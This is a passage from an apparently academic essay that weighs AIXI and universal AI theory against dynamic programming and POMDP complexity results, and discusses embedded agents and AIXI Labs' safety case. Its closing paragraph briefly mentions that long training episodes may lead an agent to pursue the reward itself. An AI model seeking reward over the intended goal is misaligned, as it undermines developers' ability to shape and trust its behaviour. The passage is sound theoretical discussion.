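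We can exclude such cases by assuming that the environment is recoverable, which means that if an agent behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy, the value it has lost goes to zero as t grows. Whether this holds depends on the discounting as well as the environment. For example, if recovery from any mistake takes 20 steps without reward, and every later step gives a reward of 1, then with γ = 0.9 a mistake loses 88 percent of the value whenever it happens. With the slower discounting of e^(−√t)/√t, a mistake at step one million loses about 1 percent.

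In a recoverable environment, if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret over m steps that grows more slowly than m. Its average loss per step therefore goes to zero. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so under these conditions it achieves this in every recoverable environment in its class. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and an agent that acted at random for its first billion steps before starting to sample would have the same guarantee.

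## Whether an incomputable ideal can guide practical research

The convergence theorems compare an agent with the best policy for the true environment, but they don't measure how close a program comes to AIXI. In dynamic programming, Bellman and Dreyfus could test their polynomial approximation because they had the full table for a one-variable problem, and the two answers differed by less than 1 percent. Nobody can test a program against AIXI this way.

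### The argument from solved cases

Leike and Hutter require only that an ideal be limit computable, which is a weaker condition than computability. In their view, an ideal that fails this test would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI passes if it uses the recursive value function and only has to come within ε of the optimal value, so they conclude that they have reached their goal.

But a researcher can't tell how much progress a program that approaches AIXI has made. If two approximations recommend different actions, running the staged program for another month produces a third recommendation, which may be worse than either. If the disagreement concerned a Markov decision process with six states, we could solve it exactly and see which program was right. We trust a shortcut on large problems partly because it has passed this kind of check on small ones.

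Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW against a different standard, the best possible score where they knew it, such as 1/18 of a point per hand in Kuhn poker. That figure follows from the rules of the game and the opponent's strategy, so it is the value of AIμ. A score close to it shows that the agent learned to play poker, but not that it resembles AIXI, because nobody knows how AIXI would have scored after the same number of hands.

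### When the agent cannot see the state

Defenders of AIXI can reply that dynamic programming also stops giving exact solutions outside small tables, and even in tiny problems if the state is hidden. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent knows all the probabilities and rewards, but at each step it receives only an observation, which several states may share. It therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each state, and updates it with Bayes' rule.

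In the Tiger task, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door. After one growl from the left, the belief rises to 0.85. Opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.970, and opening the right door is worth 6.7.

We can replace the states in Bellman's equation with beliefs, but a table then needs a row for every belief. Even a problem with two doors has infinitely many beliefs, because each extra growl from the left produces a new one.

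Complexity theory measures how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its description. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. If any PSPACE-complete problem had a polynomial-time solution, every problem in PSPACE would have one. EXP-hard problems provably take more than polynomial time.

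| Planning problem | Does the best value exceed a given number? | Finding the best value to within a chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Visible states, listed in a table | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| Visible states, compressed description | EXP-hard | EXP-hard |
| Hidden states, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden states, no last step, discounted rewards | Undecidable | Computable |
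| Hidden states, no last step, long-run average reward | Undecidable | Not computable |

The second row covers problems like Bellman's factory machine, whose rules fit on a page but whose table would have ten billion rows. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) report in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for compressed descriptions, finding even an approximately optimal policy is EXP-hard. The curse of dimensionality can therefore make approximation intractable too, even when the state is fully observable.

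*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits the result for a fixed number of steps to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. That result assumes that a horizon of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 symbols to the problem's description. Brice and colleagues know of no result that settles the complexity when the horizon is written in binary, where 1,000 takes only ten digits.

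Madani and colleagues proved that no program can always decide whether the best value exceeds a given threshold when there is no last step, with or without discounting. With discounting, the difficulty comes only from ties. Suppose γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the best value is 0.503, planning 56 steps ahead is enough to settle the question, because all later rewards together are worth less than 0.003. The same is true if the value is 0.497. If it is exactly 0.5, a program may keep looking further ahead forever. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses the same kind of search for a wider class of problems, and proves that the search halts exactly when the value is above the threshold.

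So discounted planning with hidden states is like AIμ in that a small tolerance removes the difficulty. Lusena and colleagues note that the standard algorithms for problems with no last step may never halt, but that we can stop them once the policy is within ε of optimal, a condition that a program can check.

Without discounting, this control over the error disappears. Suppose one state is a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and all other states give 0. The long-run average reward is then the probability of ever reaching the goal. A program can calculate the best probability of reaching it within any given number of steps, and these probabilities rise towards the true value as the number of steps grows. But no general method can bound how far they are from it, so the true value is only lower semicomputable, like the Solomonoff prior M.

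Restricting the problem can restore the bound. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) gives a method that approximates the reachability value to any accuracy for one subclass of these problems, even though the agent may reach infinitely many beliefs. The method's running time is triply exponential, and the paper leaves open whether a faster one exists.

Researchers working on such problems have often done without guarantees. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes the field's heuristic methods as "approximations without the error parameter". Lusena and colleagues explain why this is reasonable. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every POMDP with a fixed number of steps, so a designer has to choose between speed and a guarantee. This is a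 worst-case result, and they stress that fast algorithms come close to the optimum in many instances.

### How far the parallel holds

An ideal can be useful even if we cannot compute it exactly in every case. Engineers use POMDPs, for example, although no method solves all of them exactly. But POMDP researchers can test a heuristic on small discounted problems with known error bounds.

If a Bayesian agent has a short list of candidate environments, each with finitely many states, it faces a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the identity of the true environment. The agent with two kinds of right lever is an example. Having to learn an unknown environment therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out dynamic programming.

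Brice and colleagues show that we can even drop the prior. In their problem, an opponent picks one of n environments, and the agent maximizes the reward it can guarantee in all of them. They prefer this goal because averaging over an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one environment, which is also the problem with AIXI's dogmatic priors. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only 0, but tossing a fair coin between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. In general, the agent needs to randomize over at most n fixed policies, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

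The parallel with POMDPs fails when the list contains every program, because AIXI then has no small cases that are computable. Even with a single lever, a reward of 0 or 1, and one step left, Putnam's construction shows that no program can compute ξ's prediction after every history, whichever universal machine we choose. Shortening the agent's life or removing actions makes a POMDP easier to solve, but it does not make ξ computable.

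We can create solvable cases by shortening the list of programs, for instance to those of at most 20 bits that run for at most a million steps. A researcher could then compare a fast approximation with the exact solution for that list to test how well the approximation plans and updates its weights. The comparison would not show what the missing programs would have contributed. An agent with a short list is a different agent from AIXI, whereas a small Markov decision process is still a complete instance of Bellman's problem.

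AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that started in July 2026 and includes the computer scientist Cole Wyeth, defends studying AIXI on other grounds. It argues that demanding algorithms that are efficient in the worst case is too restrictive, since artificial intelligence has always used learned heuristics on problems that have no fast general solution. This answers the complaint about speed, but researchers have no solved cases on which to test a heuristic for AIXI, as they do for hard puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a thousand cities.

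### AIXI as a paradigm

Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, makes the most ambitious proposal for AIXI. The introduction to Wyeth's series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, proposes universal artificial intelligence as a "central paradigm" for the theory of agents. Critics usually describe AIXI's limitations informally, but Wyeth wants to state them as theorems within the theory and expects that many can be fixed there or never arise in practice.

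In a March 2026 post, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth places AIXI halfway between mainstream machine learning and the abstract study of ideal agents associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Wyeth's view, AIXI assumes about the right amount of access to a system's internals, because it consists of a predictive model that we can treat as a black box, a reward signal, and a planner that uses both. Before reinforcement learning, language models fit the description of the predictive model well, since they output explicit probabilities. Wyeth concedes that reinforcement learning then produces a policy without any visible planning step, so the theory may overestimate how much we can see.

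Wyeth also expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all, and so hopes to transfer guarantees that still hold when quantities change by a constant factor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors limit which guarantees can transfer. On-policy convergence still holds under such a prior, but most claims about which action AIXI takes do not.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, use AIXI more modestly in studying the path from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations of experts. Forecasters can extrapolate upwards from present systems, and AIXI sets an upper limit on what is possible. The paper compares AIXI's relation to practical AI with the relation of thermodynamics to the combustion engine, where the theory doesn't include instructions for building the machine.

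The thermodynamic limit on engine efficiency is a more useful benchmark than AIXI. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can be at most 50 percent efficient, so an engineer whose engine reaches 35 percent knows how much room is left. AIXI gives no such number for any task, and a different universal machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They instead define superintelligence by comparison with people, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

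### An agent outside its world

Another objection would remain even if we had a machine that could compute AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind and body, and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI system, however, runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. AIXI's mixture also contains only environments that a program can approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than those environments, so none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it.

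One repair, reflective AIXI, enlarges the mixture to include environments that can use a reflective oracle, the device behind AIQI's grain of truth. The agent uses the same oracle, so it is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. A limit computable reflective oracle exists, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that a randomized program can therefore approach reflective AIXI, which is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. They consider the agent's unlimited computation a serious limitation, since it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improving its own abilities.

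Meulemans and colleagues go further and have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Suppose an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other receives 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because if the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 0.6p and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, which is always more. An agent that considers universes containing both players can use its own choice as evidence about the copy's. It then compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. A Solomonoff prior encourages this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

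These repairs put the agent inside its world but do not count the work of computing its actions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) raises the same objection to AIXI, whose policy maximizes reward regardless of how much computation it requires. An environment with a short program may still take enormous effort to predict, and a real agent gains a great deal by doing that work once and storing the result. AIXI's equation gives a stored result no value because it assumes the agent always has every answer without doing any work. The paper studies what agents can achieve with a fixed amount of work when their retained state can hold programs, learned parameters and unfinished calculations.

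*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* models an agent with limited capacity as a small automaton inside a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The world always has more states than the agent can store, so to the agent it looks like a POMDP with infinitely many states. The paper's objective rewards behaviour that keeps growing more complex while remaining predictable from experience, and an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal by this measure. A researcher who took AIXI as the ideal might overlook the need to keep learning, because AIXI never has to forget one thing to make room for another.

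### Which version did the work

In a March post, Wyeth mentions that Shane Legg studied AIXI before co-founding DeepMind, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended algorithmic information theory for understanding how neural networks generalize. These examples may suggest that AIXI influenced people, but they do not show that the equation helped anyone build anything. Wyeth, who acknowledges a career interest in the theory, also notes that researchers who ignored AIXI are less likely to come to mind.

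MC-AIXI-CTW is a stronger example of AIXI guiding practical research, since its design was based on AIXI. But the agent's guarantees and results apply to a computable mixture of suffix trees, and none of its calculations used the incomputable sum over programs.

In model-free reinforcement learning, practice influenced theory. Kim and Lee observe that most practical work uses methods that learn values or policies directly from experience, while every earlier universal agent used a model of its environment. Whether a model-free method could also be optimal had long been an open problem. They showed that it could with AIQI, which they describe as essentially a form of Monte Carlo control, a standard practical method.

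Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern developments, but argue that training a large language model to predict diverse data resembles a limited form of universal compression, and that adding explicit planning would follow AIXI's recipe. This comparison may suggest useful experiments. But a model trained to predict text would approach the mixture that generated its data whether or not that mixture was universal, so this explanation of its success requires only a computable prior.

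The work on embedded prediction depends more heavily on the incomputable theory. Meulemans and colleagues first derive how their agents behave together by assuming a grain of truth, which a small computable class might also satisfy. They then need reflective oracles and a Solomonoff prior to show that the assumption can hold for a class that includes all computable universes. The big-world view defines its objective using algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute, so its experiments use a learning algorithm's prediction error instead. In those experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks improved with size.

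AIXI Labs argues for AIXI on safety grounds. It says that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps, the irreversible mistakes that matter most when an agent is powerful, and that AIXI is the simplest model that can describe the problem. But two environments are enough to describe a trap, such as the arm that might end all reward, and a program can solve that case exactly. The universal mixture is needed for the broader claim that conclusions about AIXI will carry over to powerful systems nobody has built yet.

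AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, and admits that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. A commenter on its announcement finds it plausible that someone can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train will do so. Developers use reward to shape behaviour, usually over short episodes, and they have a reason to keep episodes short if longer ones make an agent pursue the reward itself.
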